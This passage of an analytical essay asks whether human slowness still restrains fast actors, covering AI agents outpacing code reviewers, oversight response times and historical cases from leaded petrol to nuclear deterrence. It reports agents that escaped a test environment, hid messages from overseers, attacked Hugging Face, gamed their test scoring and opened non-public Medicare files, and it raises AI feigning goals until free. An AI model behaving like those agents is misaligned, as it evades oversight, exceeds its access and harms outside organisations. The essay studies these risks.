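The best reply to Kelly is that an actor can choose work that involves less waiting. It could write software, trade or send messages at its own speed and never build a laboratory. But digital work also depends on slower people. A trader who wants a tenth of a large company has to find shareholders willing to sell, and the price usually rises as the buying continues. An AI system can talk to a million people at once, but they won't listen much faster than usual, and it still has to wait for an election to get their votes.

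Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams in some digital fields, such as forecasting elections and similar events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They contrast forecasting with chess, where a computer gains a decisive advantage from a huge number of calculations. Their prediction predates the current models and concerns the quality of each forecast or message. An actor that is no more persuasive than a skilled person but can hold a million conversations at once might still change an election result.

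The share of time that work in a field usually spends waiting can overstate how much protection the waiting gives. Someone trying to cure a disease has to run the experiments it requires, but someone trying to gain money or power can compare a hundred plans, drop any that depend on a factory or a vote, and carry out the one with the least waiting.

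## What happens when AI agents work inside an organization run by people?

Even a plan that needs no laboratory or factory may need a colleague's approval. Many organizations that use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, require a person to approve the results. If agents produce results faster than people can check them, the organization has to slow the agents down, check less carefully or let machines approve the work.

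### When proposals arrive faster than people can check them

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes the mismatch between agents and human reviewers with two rates. G is the number of decisions needing approval that arrive in a given time, and H is the number that people can properly check in that time. To check a decision properly, a reviewer must understand what it would do and how it could go wrong. Running more agents raises G with no obvious limit, while H grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers.

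Suppose a reviewer has 30 hours a week to check changes to a company's software and needs an hour for each, so H is 30 a week:

| Changes arriving each week (G) | Time available for each | Backlog after ten weeks if each check still takes an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 2 hours | Small |
| 27 | 67 minutes | Small, but changes already queue |
| 60 | 30 minutes | About 300 |
| 300 | 6 minutes | About 2,700 |

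Queues form even while G is below H, for the reason given by the utilization formula in the section on waiting. Once G exceeds H, the backlog keeps growing unless the reviewer spends less time on each change.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that quality drops suddenly once that time falls below some minimum. The reviewer can then no longer work out what a change does, and approves it because of some easier sign, such as a message that the automated tests passed. They call this ritual review. It begins when G reaches τ (the Greek letter tau) times H. The value of τ depends on how hard the decisions are and on the reviewer's skill and tools. They don't estimate it, because their argument requires only that it exists.

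Past that point, the reviewer still has the authority to approve a change but doesn't understand it well enough to take responsibility for it, and nobody else has both the authority and the understanding. This is the "responsibility vacuum" in the paper's title. The argument assumes that agents can outpace any fixed number of reviewers, that a person must formally approve each decision, that nobody is responsible for decisions as a group, and that the organization values output over careful checking. It applies only to decisions that are hard or impossible to undo.

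Romanchuk and Bondar think more automated testing makes the problem worse. Reading a test result takes less time than reading code, so a busy reviewer reads the result instead, and the tests cover only what somebody thought to test. This may be too pessimistic about mistakes, since a good test can catch a fault that a tired reader would miss. A company could release fewer faults while its reviewers understood less of what they approved. The paper has no data on the number of faults or on reviewers' understanding.

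### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened at one company when G rose. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

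The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

AI's share of the doubling is less certain. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and the most productive ones started early. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and used coworkers' output in the same months to remove company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average gains since adoption of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero.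 He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The effect on reviewers does not depend on what caused the increase. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Combining this growth with the shares that He and colleagues report gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests:

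| What a person did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved about twice as many without comment. This is what we would expect if H were fixed. It also suggests that reviewers kept giving some changes a real review and let the rest through, whereas the table of review times assumes they spread their attention ever more thinly over everything. But reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so comments are only a rough guide to how much people checked.

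AI reviewers took on much of the code review. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89 percent to 68 percent. Late in the period, the company also began letting software approve some changes.

Careful review slowed when AI-written code surged. He and colleagues timed each pull request from its first saved change to its merge. Among those that a person reviewed with comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at the peak, and 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests together, the same measure peaked near 66 hours and then fell. The company recovered its speed mainly by merging more work without human review, since careful reviews had not returned to their earlier pace.

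He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. But these measures miss slow damage, such as code that nobody will understand well enough to modify in two years. The company was also unusually favorable for AI, with many new projects and no limit on what developers could spend on the tools. In code begun before 2022, the average gain was only about 12 percent, which could be due to chance.

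Romanchuk and Bondar count merging code as a decision that is hard or impossible to undo, but this company regularly undid merges. Their argument fits better where a mistake reaches customers or destroys data before anyone notices it.

### Executives and evaluators

Software reviewers see many small proposals, while executives make fewer, larger decisions. In October 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey published *The judgment bottleneck*, a report on how companies use AI to plan strategy. La Nación's *La IA corre, el juicio camina* describes an example from the report, in which an executive used to give a strategy team instructions on Monday and have a week before the team needed him again. Now the team comes back within hours with finished work, and he says he can't review it all.

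A junior team at another company used AI to produce analyses 10 to 20 times faster and compare three to five times as many scenarios, according to The Tribune's *AI-generated analysis may slow strategic decisions without human oversight*. Executives then took longer to review the results because they could not tell which assumptions and data the analyses relied on. The article cites McKinsey's summary that AI has sped up analysis, but people still make judgments at human speed.

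Executives can spend longer reviewing an analysis and still decide sooner if the analysis arrives earlier. One of McKinsey's teams cut a financial analysis from five weeks to less than two days. If the executives had previously taken another two weeks to decide, the whole process took 35 working days. They would now have to take more than 33 days, up from 10, for the decision to come later than before. McKinsey's warning that leaders "may even" decide more slowly is plausible for people who receive many such analyses at once, but its examples, which are anecdotes from a firm that sells advice to executives, don't establish it.

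*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when the agents don't wait. Relic is a system in which a team of AI agents turns recurring problems into binding rules for its later work. Four members of the research team who had not helped build it tried two ways of working with an organization of such agents. In one, they had an AI secretary but still saw most of the agents' tasks, reviews and rules. In the other, the secretary summarized all this and showed them mainly what needed their judgment, with the evidence available on request.

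All four found the summaries easier to follow, but they still thought too slowly to keep up. While they read the evidence or considered whether to approve something, agents elsewhere in the organization kept working, and sometimes another agent with enough authority settled the matter before the person answered. The interface could pause the organization, but that slowed the agents to the person's speed. These were informal trials by colleagues of the designers, with no timings, so they show that the problem can arise but give little evidence of how often it does.

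How much time agents lose by pausing depends on what they pause for. Suppose the agents work for six minutes between questions and a person needs 30 minutes to answer each one. If everything stops for every question, ten questions take six hours, and agents that worked twice as fast would save only half an hour. If the agents stop only for the one question in ten that concerns something they cannot undo, and keep working while the person considers the others, the same work takes an hour and a half. Du and colleagues suggest this kind of rule, along with deadlines after which another authorized member may decide. Deadlines keep the work moving, but someone else may make the decision before a person who needs more time has finished thinking.

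Agents that keep working may be producing bad work. In Du and colleagues' main experiment, the best-performing teams fully met only about 20 percent of the groups of requirements for the software they were building. At that level of reliability, the organization may lose little when a person slows the agents down.

### Three possible outcomes

An organization can hire more reviewers or give them better tools, but both only postpone the problem if the number of agents keeps growing. After that, the possibilities are the following:

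| Outcome | Speed | Who understands the decision | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People set the pace | Human speed at every approval | The person who approves it | A paused Relic team |
| Review becomes superficial | Close to machine speed | Possibly nobody | An approval given after a glance at the test results |
| Machines decide | Machine speed | At most a machine | Automatic approval of pull requests |

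When people set the pace, the organization remains about as slow as its approvers, and outsiders keep whatever protection that slowness gives them. The agents still give executives more options to choose from. McKinsey also suggests that a company could review its allocation of money quarterly or monthly instead of once a year.

Superficial review is the hardest outcome to see from outside because, as Romanchuk and Bondar point out, the records look the same whether the approver studied a change for an hour or glanced at a test result. As the first section described, corporations are also restrained by staff who may refuse to take part in something harmful. An employee who approves 300 changes a week without understanding them is in a poor position to refuse any of them. The employee can still stop the process if somebody else notices a problem and warns them, which may matter a good deal.

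When machines decide, both the delay and the employee are removed from the decision. Accuracy may improve on decisions that software can check well, such as whether a payment matches an order. The organization may also know more clearly which decisions a person has considered, because nobody mistakes an automatic approval for a person's judgment.

Romanchuk and Bondar recommend making someone responsible for a batch of decisions or for the whole system. Suppose one manager is responsible for the 300 changes that arrive each week and checks 30 of them at random. If 15 of the 300 contain a fault, the manager has about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one. This check is a good way to learn whether the agents are working properly, but it misses most of the faults, so it suits only mistakes that the company can undo.

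### How competition changes the choice

Whether a company gains by skipping review depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose each change is worth $1,000 to the company, one change in 20 contains a fault, and a reviewer who can check 30 changes a week finds and corrects every fault in them. Agents produce 300 changes a week. If the company can guess which changes are risky, it might find nine of the 15 faults by checking the 30 riskiest. The company's weekly gain would then be:

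| Policy | Changes released | Faults released | Gain if a fault costs $10,000 | Gain if a fault costs $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check everything released | 30 | 0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Check the 30 riskiest | 300 | 6 | $240,000 | −$300,000 |
| Check nothing | 300 | 15 | $150,000 | −$1,200,000 |

When faults are cheap, a company that checks every change earns an eighth as much as a rival that checks only the riskiest ones, and faster agents widen the gap. When faults are expensive, only the company that checks everything makes money. If customers bear the cost, as the buyers of the faulty heaters would, the company earns $300,000 a week by checking nothing, however much harm it does. Companies therefore face the most competitive pressure to cut human review where mistakes are cheap or somebody else pays for them.

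A company may also not know how much harm a mistake can do until it happens. If it has released thousands of unchecked changes without trouble, it will tend to conclude that faults do little harm, even if one in ten thousand could ruin it. Meanwhile, its reviewers may lose the skill to find such a fault. McKinsey similarly warns that junior staff who leave analysis to AI may never develop the judgment they will need as executives.

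The existing evidence fits this pattern loosely. At the company that He and colleagues studied, where most mistakes were probably easy to correct, people reviewed some work superficially and machines made other decisions. In 2025 the slowest reviews took longer and longer, as they would if people were setting the pace, and then the company let more work bypass human review. In McKinsey's examples, where a decision might commit a company for years, executives apparently spent longer on their reviews instead of skipping them. According to La Nación, McKinsey recommends a similar division, in which companies automate routine decisions such as fraud checks under clear rules, have people lead uncertain ones such as entering a new market, and leave decisions such as mergers to a person who is accountable for them.

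None of this shows that competition caused people to review less. The pressure at He and colleagues' company came from its chief technology officer, whose target counted merged changes and did not measure how much people reviewed. Heavy competition might have led a company to do the same sooner, and a different target might have prevented it. The earlier meta-analysis found a modest link between decision speed and performance, which is a reason to doubt that slow reviewers would quickly ruin a firm. But none of the firms it covered faced a rival with agents that could do weeks of work in a day. Laws that require a person to decide can also remove the advantage of skipping review, if regulators enforce them on every competitor.

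### How long do people take to stop an agent?

People can also review what agents have already done, as long as they can stop the agents in time. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies measure their response time to their own agents. They divide it into the time from the agent's action to an automatic warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy.

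In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The company ended the run two and a half hours after that. Nearly nine-tenths of the delay came after a person had begun looking at the problem, so a faster alarm would have helped little. An agent writing 100 tokens a second would have produced about 675,000 words in those two and a half hours.

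A single incident may not be typical, and an average could hide the more dangerous case, in which many warnings arrive at once. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 warnings at a company whose staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly two years. They acknowledge that reviewers could work faster in an emergency, but the staff would have to work a hundred times as fast to finish within a week.

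## Do others rely on organizations being slow?

OpenAI took almost three hours to end the run of an agent that its monitors had flagged. That was fast enough if the agent could do little harm in that time, and far too slow if it needed only a minute to do something nobody could undo. The safeguard argument depends on the same comparison. Others can stop an action only if:

time to detect it + time to decide + time to act < time the actor needs to reach the point of no return

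The left side is the response time. Dividing it by the right side gives a ratio, and others can still stop the action as long as the ratio is below 1. In the heater example, the regulator needed ten weeks, two of them to clear the shops, and the company needed twelve to sell its stock. The table shows what happens to the ratio when one or both of them speed up:

| Case | Regulator's response | Company's sale | Ratio | In time? |
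| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the first section | 10 weeks | 12 weeks | 0.8 | Yes |
| Both ten times faster | 1 week | 1.2 weeks | 0.8 | Yes |
| Only the company ten times faster | 10 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 8.3 | No |
| Both ten times faster, but clearing the shops still takes two weeks | 2.8 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 2.3 | No |
| Regulator notices and decides ten times faster, but customers buy at the usual pace | 2.8 weeks | 12 weeks | 0.2 | Yes |

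Speeding up both sides equally changes nothing. What matters is which side has more work that faster thinking can't shorten.

The clock starts when the company begins to sell, even if nobody outside knows, so secrecy helps an actor as much as speed does. A ratio below 1 gives others only the chance to stop the action, and they also need the will and the power.

### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

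Regulators had plenty of time to stop leaded petrol. General Motors found in 1921 that a lead compound stops engines from knocking, and the fuel went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant that made the compound died of lead poisoning, and New York City banned the fuel. The makers suspended sales in May 1925 while a committee appointed by the surgeon general, the US government's chief public health doctor, studied the danger.

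In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, though it warned that wider use might bring problems its short study had missed. Sales resumed. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency first ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol. The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

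The authorities therefore noticed the danger within two years, and sales stopped before most petrol contained lead. The government then made the wrong decision and did not act again for 47 years. During that time, the industry funded most of the research on lead, and no federal agency had clear power over the fuel. A slower General Motors would not have changed either. Lead can permanently damage a child's brain, so each year of delay did lasting harm to some children.

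In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments did not agree to cut production until 1987, but that was soon enough because the damage built up over decades. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

But governments had that time because it took decades for enough gas to reach the upper atmosphere, and the makers first had to sell millions of refrigerators and spray cans. If AI systems had run every CFC manufacturer and made each decision in a minute, governments would have had almost as long to respond.

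### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023, a bank's customers moved too fast for officials. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, announced on Wednesday, March 8, that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities. On Thursday its customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank* reports that they tried to withdraw $42 billion. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday.

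The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023), from a regional branch of the US central bank, compares the run with earlier ones:

| Bank | Year | Share withdrawn | Business days | Average per business day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continental Illinois | 1984 | 30% | 7 | 4.3% |
| Wachovia | 2008 | 4.4% | 15 | 0.3% |
| Washington Mutual | 2008 | 10.1% | 12 | 0.8% |
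| Silicon Valley Bank | 2023 | 25% | 1 | 25% |

Customers had scheduled another 62 percent for Friday, which the bank could not have paid.

The St. Louis Fed attributes only part of the speed to smartphones. Large companies, which withdraw most of the money in such runs, could already move deposits electronically in 1984, and by 1977 a transfer between banks took a few minutes. The essay estimates that newer technology saved smaller depositors a few hours, or a day or two. The larger change was that Silicon Valley Bank's customers knew one another and had the same investors, some of whom advised them to leave. The customers heard the same advice at about the same time, though they didn't read or think faster than the depositors of 1984. Organizations could likewise become faster without AI if the people in them shared information better.

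Officials had more success after the bank closed. *Bank Oversight* (Barr, 2023), testimony to Congress by the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, reports that on Sunday, March 12, the Treasury secretary approved a guarantee of all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The decision needed the support of two boards, and officials reached it over a weekend, when most banks are closed. Customers regained access to their money before many of them missed a payroll. The guarantee did not end every run, though. First Republic, another bank with many uninsured deposits, lost 57 percent of its deposits within about two weeks.

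Supervisors had far longer than a weekend to deal with the bank's underlying problems. Their warnings began about 15 months before the run. They issued six findings about its ability to meet withdrawals near the end of 2021 and three about its management in May 2022, and lowered its management rating that summer. In October and November they raised concerns about its exposure to rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve's own review (2023) concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

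The bank's growth also outpaced the rules. According to the Federal Reserve, it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and a director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. Barr notes that the Fed's stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a crisis, would not have covered the bank until 2024, three years after it passed the $100 billion threshold.

The Silicon Valley Bank case therefore only partly supports the safeguard argument. A run that lasted ten days, as in 1984, would have given officials time to arrange a rescue or a sale. But they had not dealt with the cause of the run, despite having more than a year to do so.

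### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed most of the following dates from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-May | Agents in training at OpenAI begin leaving one another unauthorized messages |
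| July 4 | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI deletes the messages and closes the gap |
| July 8 | Agents find another way to communicate |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent; OpenAI asks whether it is affected itself |
| July 19 | OpenAI identifies an attack on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and learns that its own agents were responsible |
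| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company running the agents found out nine days after the attack began, when Hugging Face had already noticed and announced it. That company had received a warning on July 4, but its fix lasted only four days.

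The agents went from a foothold in Hugging Face's systems to control of several parts of them in under 13 hours. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The company took its systems back, but if losing control of them had been irreversible, its response would have been almost four times too slow. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that METR, which examined the agents' records with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that the agents were collaborating to manipulate the scoring of their test. An attacker that wanted to destroy data could have used those 13 hours to do that instead.

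Hugging Face also used AI in its response. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said that safety restrictions on several commercial models kept the company from using them to analyze the attack, so it switched to an open model, which users can run and adapt themselves (ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*). Attackers and defenders may not speed up equally even when both use AI, since safeguards slowed the defender in this case.

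The investigation took much longer than the attack. On July 30, Hugging Face was still correcting its account of who had been involved (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). The main reports appeared on August 26, and the METR and Redwood review covers only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review leaves out the week that matters most for measuring OpenAI's response time, when the company had not yet connected the attack to its own agents. METR's estimate that about 700 agents took part is approximate because METR needed AI agents to help read the records and some activity was never recorded.

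### Medicare, June to September 2026

An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these times, in Australian Eastern time, from emails and text messages released in parliament. It was still June 18 in the United States when the breach took place.

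| Time | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 19, 4–5 a.m. | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the website has the flaw | 88 |
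| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of past agent runs. It did not notice the breach for the first 54 of the 92 days and took another 29 to report it, so about nine-tenths of the period had passed before the government received the email. The email went to an address for tips from the public, although Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week earlier, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. At a parliamentary inquiry in October, OpenAI admitted that its initial responses fell short (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)).

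If the agent had been copying patient records, a response after 54 days could not have retrieved them. OpenAI's review found no sign that it opened any, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor.

Services Australia took a day and a half to open OpenAI's email reporting the flaw and about four more days to confirm it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said attackers used to need about two and a half years to exploit a flaw after someone detected it and now need about ten hours. HeadTopics gives no source for his figures. If ten hours is roughly right, a hostile agent that found the flaw when OpenAI reported it could have exploited it before anybody at the agency read the email.

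The agents' work took hours and the human response took days or months, so these two cases are good evidence that people responding at their usual pace lose to digital actors. They are weaker evidence about a serious attack, when a victim would probably put far more people on the problem. They are also cases that somebody noticed and disclosed, so they can't represent agents that left no trace.

### What else keeps organizations in check?

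Slow firms have outlasted regulators, and fast agents have so far done little lasting harm, so something other than slowness probably does much of the restraining. There are four main candidates, and AI could weaken most of them even if it worked no faster than a person:

| Restraint | Does it need a fast response from outsiders? | Would AI weaken it at human speed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff who refuse, leak or quit | No | Yes, as AI takes over their work |
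| Dependence on customers and suppliers | Not if the actor needs their agreement first | Partly, if AI replaces what they provide |
| Values shared with the people inside | No | Unknown, because nobody can yet check an AI system's values reliably |
| Laws | No, if a penalty can still follow later | Partly, because agents have nothing to lose and it may be unclear who is responsible |

These factors are hard to separate using historical evidence because every large organization so far has simultaneously been slow, staffed by people, subject to some law and dependent on others.

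**Staff.** In August 1991 Soviet officials who opposed reform tried to seize power in Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters lost largely because people they needed would not act, not because others had time to out-plan them.

Staff can also help others detect a problem sooner. Theranos, an American start-up, claimed that it could run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. In 2015, when the firm was 12 years old, two former employees told regulators and a journalist that its test results were unreliable. Inspectors arrived within weeks of one complaint.

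The number of people who know about a plan matters a great deal. Suppose each of them has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a year. If 300 people know, the chance that at least one will speak up is 95 percent:

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

If AI agents do most of the work and only ten people know, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they often don't. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests before US regulators exposed it in September 2015. Engineers at the company had known for years, but the first public evidence came from university researchers who measured exhaust on the road. Staff are an unreliable restraint, but replacing them with agents that never object would remove that restraint, however fast the agents worked.

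**Customers and suppliers.** Silicon Valley Bank's depositors punished its mismanagement in one day, after supervisors had spent more than a year trying to correct it. Customers are less likely to punish an organization when the harm falls on other people. For example, drivers liked leaded petrol because it made their engines run better, but other people breathed the lead.

Grace thinks that dependence on others may put AI systems at a serious disadvantage to people, at least at first. People draw power from society through jobs, rights, money and trust. They may decide not to give these to an AI system, and its wages, if any, will probably go to its owner. But the Hugging Face agents used other organizations' computers without asking. Dependence restrains an actor only if it can't take what it needs, and computers are easier to take over than factories.

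AI would weaken this restraint on human organizations too. A government that needs taxes, officials and soldiers has to keep enough people willing to provide them. If machines supplied much of the labor and armed force, the government could ignore more of its citizens, even if its ministers still took months to make each decision.

**Shared values.** A central bank has enormous power over an economy, but people mostly don't rely on catching its misconduct in time. They expect it to pursue stable prices within the law because its staff broadly accept that goal and would find it shocking to do otherwise. Companies share fewer goals with everyone else, but Grace notes that they share enough for many people to want companies to exist.

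One of the main disputes about AI risk is whether an AI system would share human values. Grace suspects that a system trained on many human examples may come close, much as image generators trained on many faces seldom leave out the nose. She also warns that a system might pretend to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue others, and that more examples might not remove this danger. If AI systems do come close to human values, a fast AI organization might need little outside restraint. Slowing down a system with the wrong values would give people more time to discover the problem but wouldn't fix it.

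The threat of legal punishment can deter a firm before anyone detects a violation. Volkswagen's emissions cheating went undiscovered for years but eventually cost the company more than 30 billion euros, and executives elsewhere could see that being caught late is still expensive. Suppose an illegal plan would gain a firm $100 million but carries a 40 percent chance of a $400 million fine some years later. The plan loses $60 million on average, however slowly the court works.

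Grace makes a similar point about individuals. Even particularly evil people usually avoid doing terrible things because it isn't in their interests, so society can tolerate a wider range of goals than it approves of. She expects that range to be narrower for more capable beings.

The law fits AI agents badly even when they are slow. An agent can't go to prison, and its makers can truthfully say they didn't intend what it did. The Medicare breach broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics, and the police didn't investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November the government accepted all the recommendations of a review, including compulsory reporting of such incidents. Companies had previously been free to decide whether to report them, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review also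 recommended a new offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. This would again threaten the people in charge with punishment.

Legal penalties deter only an actor that expects someone to be able to enforce them later. Volkswagen could not have become too powerful to fine in the years before it was caught. But an actor that expected to become that powerful before anyone could respond would have little reason to fear a fine, so response time would matter again. States already face a similar problem with one another, because no court above them can reliably enforce its rulings.

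## Does the balance of power between states depend on time to react?

States mostly have to restrain one another. When one grows strong enough to threaten its neighbors, the others can build up their own forces or ally against it, which international relations scholars call balancing. If balancing takes a long time, a state that gained a large lead from AI within months might escape it, and so might an AI system that no state controlled.

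| Response | Example | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calling up an army | Germany in August 1914 | About two weeks |
| Forming an alliance | NATO, after communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 | 13 months |
| Forming an alliance | France and Russia, after Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse in 1890 | Three and a half years |
| Matching a new weapon | The Soviet atomic bomb, after Hiroshima | Four years |

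States have often failed to balance against a rising power, even with decades of warning. In 2007 William Wohlforth and colleagues published eight case studies of international systems, together covering more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency towards balance. One state often came to dominate its region, as Rome did around the Mediterranean and the kingdom of Qin did in China.

Slow reactions by rival kingdoms do not explain Qin's success well. In the 350s BC, Qin began the reforms that strengthened its army, and it conquered its last rival in 221 BC. The other kingdoms saw the danger and formed several alliances against Qin, but these fell apart, partly because Qin made separate deals with their members.

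Suppose that stopping a conqueror would cost $10 billion and be worth $4 billion to each of five neighbors. The total benefit would be $20 billion, so they should act together. But no neighbor will pay $10 billion alone, and each would rather let the others pay. More time to react doesn't remove that temptation. It helps states that are willing to act together, but many were not. Wohlforth and colleagues also blame failures to balance on uncertainty about which state was the real threat and on the difficulty of copying a leader's reforms. Extra time would help more with those problems.

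### Fear of a surprise attack

Having little time to react can itself cause a war. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a homeowner who goes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to.

Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival struck first, less if it struck first itself, and nothing if both held back. It does better to strike if:

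chance that the rival attacks × 100 > loss from striking first

If a government would lose 100 by being attacked and 90 by striking first, it should strike first only if it thinks an attack is more than 90 percent likely. A faster weapon might let it destroy most of its rival's forces on the ground and cut its loss from striking first to 30. It should then strike if it thinks an attack is more than 30 percent likely. The rival can do the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to suspect the other. Schelling therefore thought weapons that reward haste were especially dangerous, even when neither side wanted war.

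The usual example is the start of the First World War. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could assemble its larger army, so every day of Russian preparation seemed to hurt Germany's chances. Russia ordered its whole army to mobilize on July 30, 1914. Germany declared war on Russia two days later and on France two days after that. The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the railway timetables for the war, because the generals believed they could not change them without throwing their armies into chaos.

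Marc Trachtenberg, another historian, doubted that the timetables had taken the decision away from the politicians. He argued that Russian and German leaders understood that mobilization would almost certainly mean war, and that the Russians ordered it because they already thought war was coming. If he is right, slower railways would have delayed the war but probably not prevented it.

Nuclear missiles leave far less time to react. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take only about ten. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide whether the report was true, and he correctly judged it a false alarm.

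Peace between nuclear powers depends less on reacting quickly than on being able to retaliate after an attack. Governments couldn't lengthen a missile's 30-minute flight, so they built forces that would survive an attack. A submarine hidden in the ocean can strike back days later, so nobody has to order that strike while the missiles are in flight. An attacker who expects retaliation has little reason to attack, just as a firm may obey the law because it expects a fine years later.

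The political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a state could not rely on AGI to destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons at once. The task is extremely complex, nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its systems from networks.

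Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) are less certain in *AI and International Security*, a paper published by OpenAI. They consider what would happen if AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have advanced as far as it otherwise would in a century. The last of the 12 new missile submarines planned by the United States would not yet have been to sea, but the science would already be fifty years ahead of where planners expected it to be when that submarine retired. The tenfold figure is hypothetical, but three NATO countries and Russia rely on submarines being hard to find.

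### Taking something before others can answer

A state can exploit its rivals' slowness by seizing something and daring them to take it back. Political scientists call this a fait accompli. Dan Altman studied land grabs made since 1918 and found that states had gained territory this way far more often than by threats.

| Territory | Seizure | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falkland Islands, 1982 | Argentina took the capital in a day | Britain recaptured it after about ten weeks |
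| Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq took the country in about two days | A coalition drove Iraq out after almost seven months |
| Crimea, 2014 | Russia went from seizing the parliament to annexation in under three weeks | Western governments imposed sanctions; Russia kept the territory |
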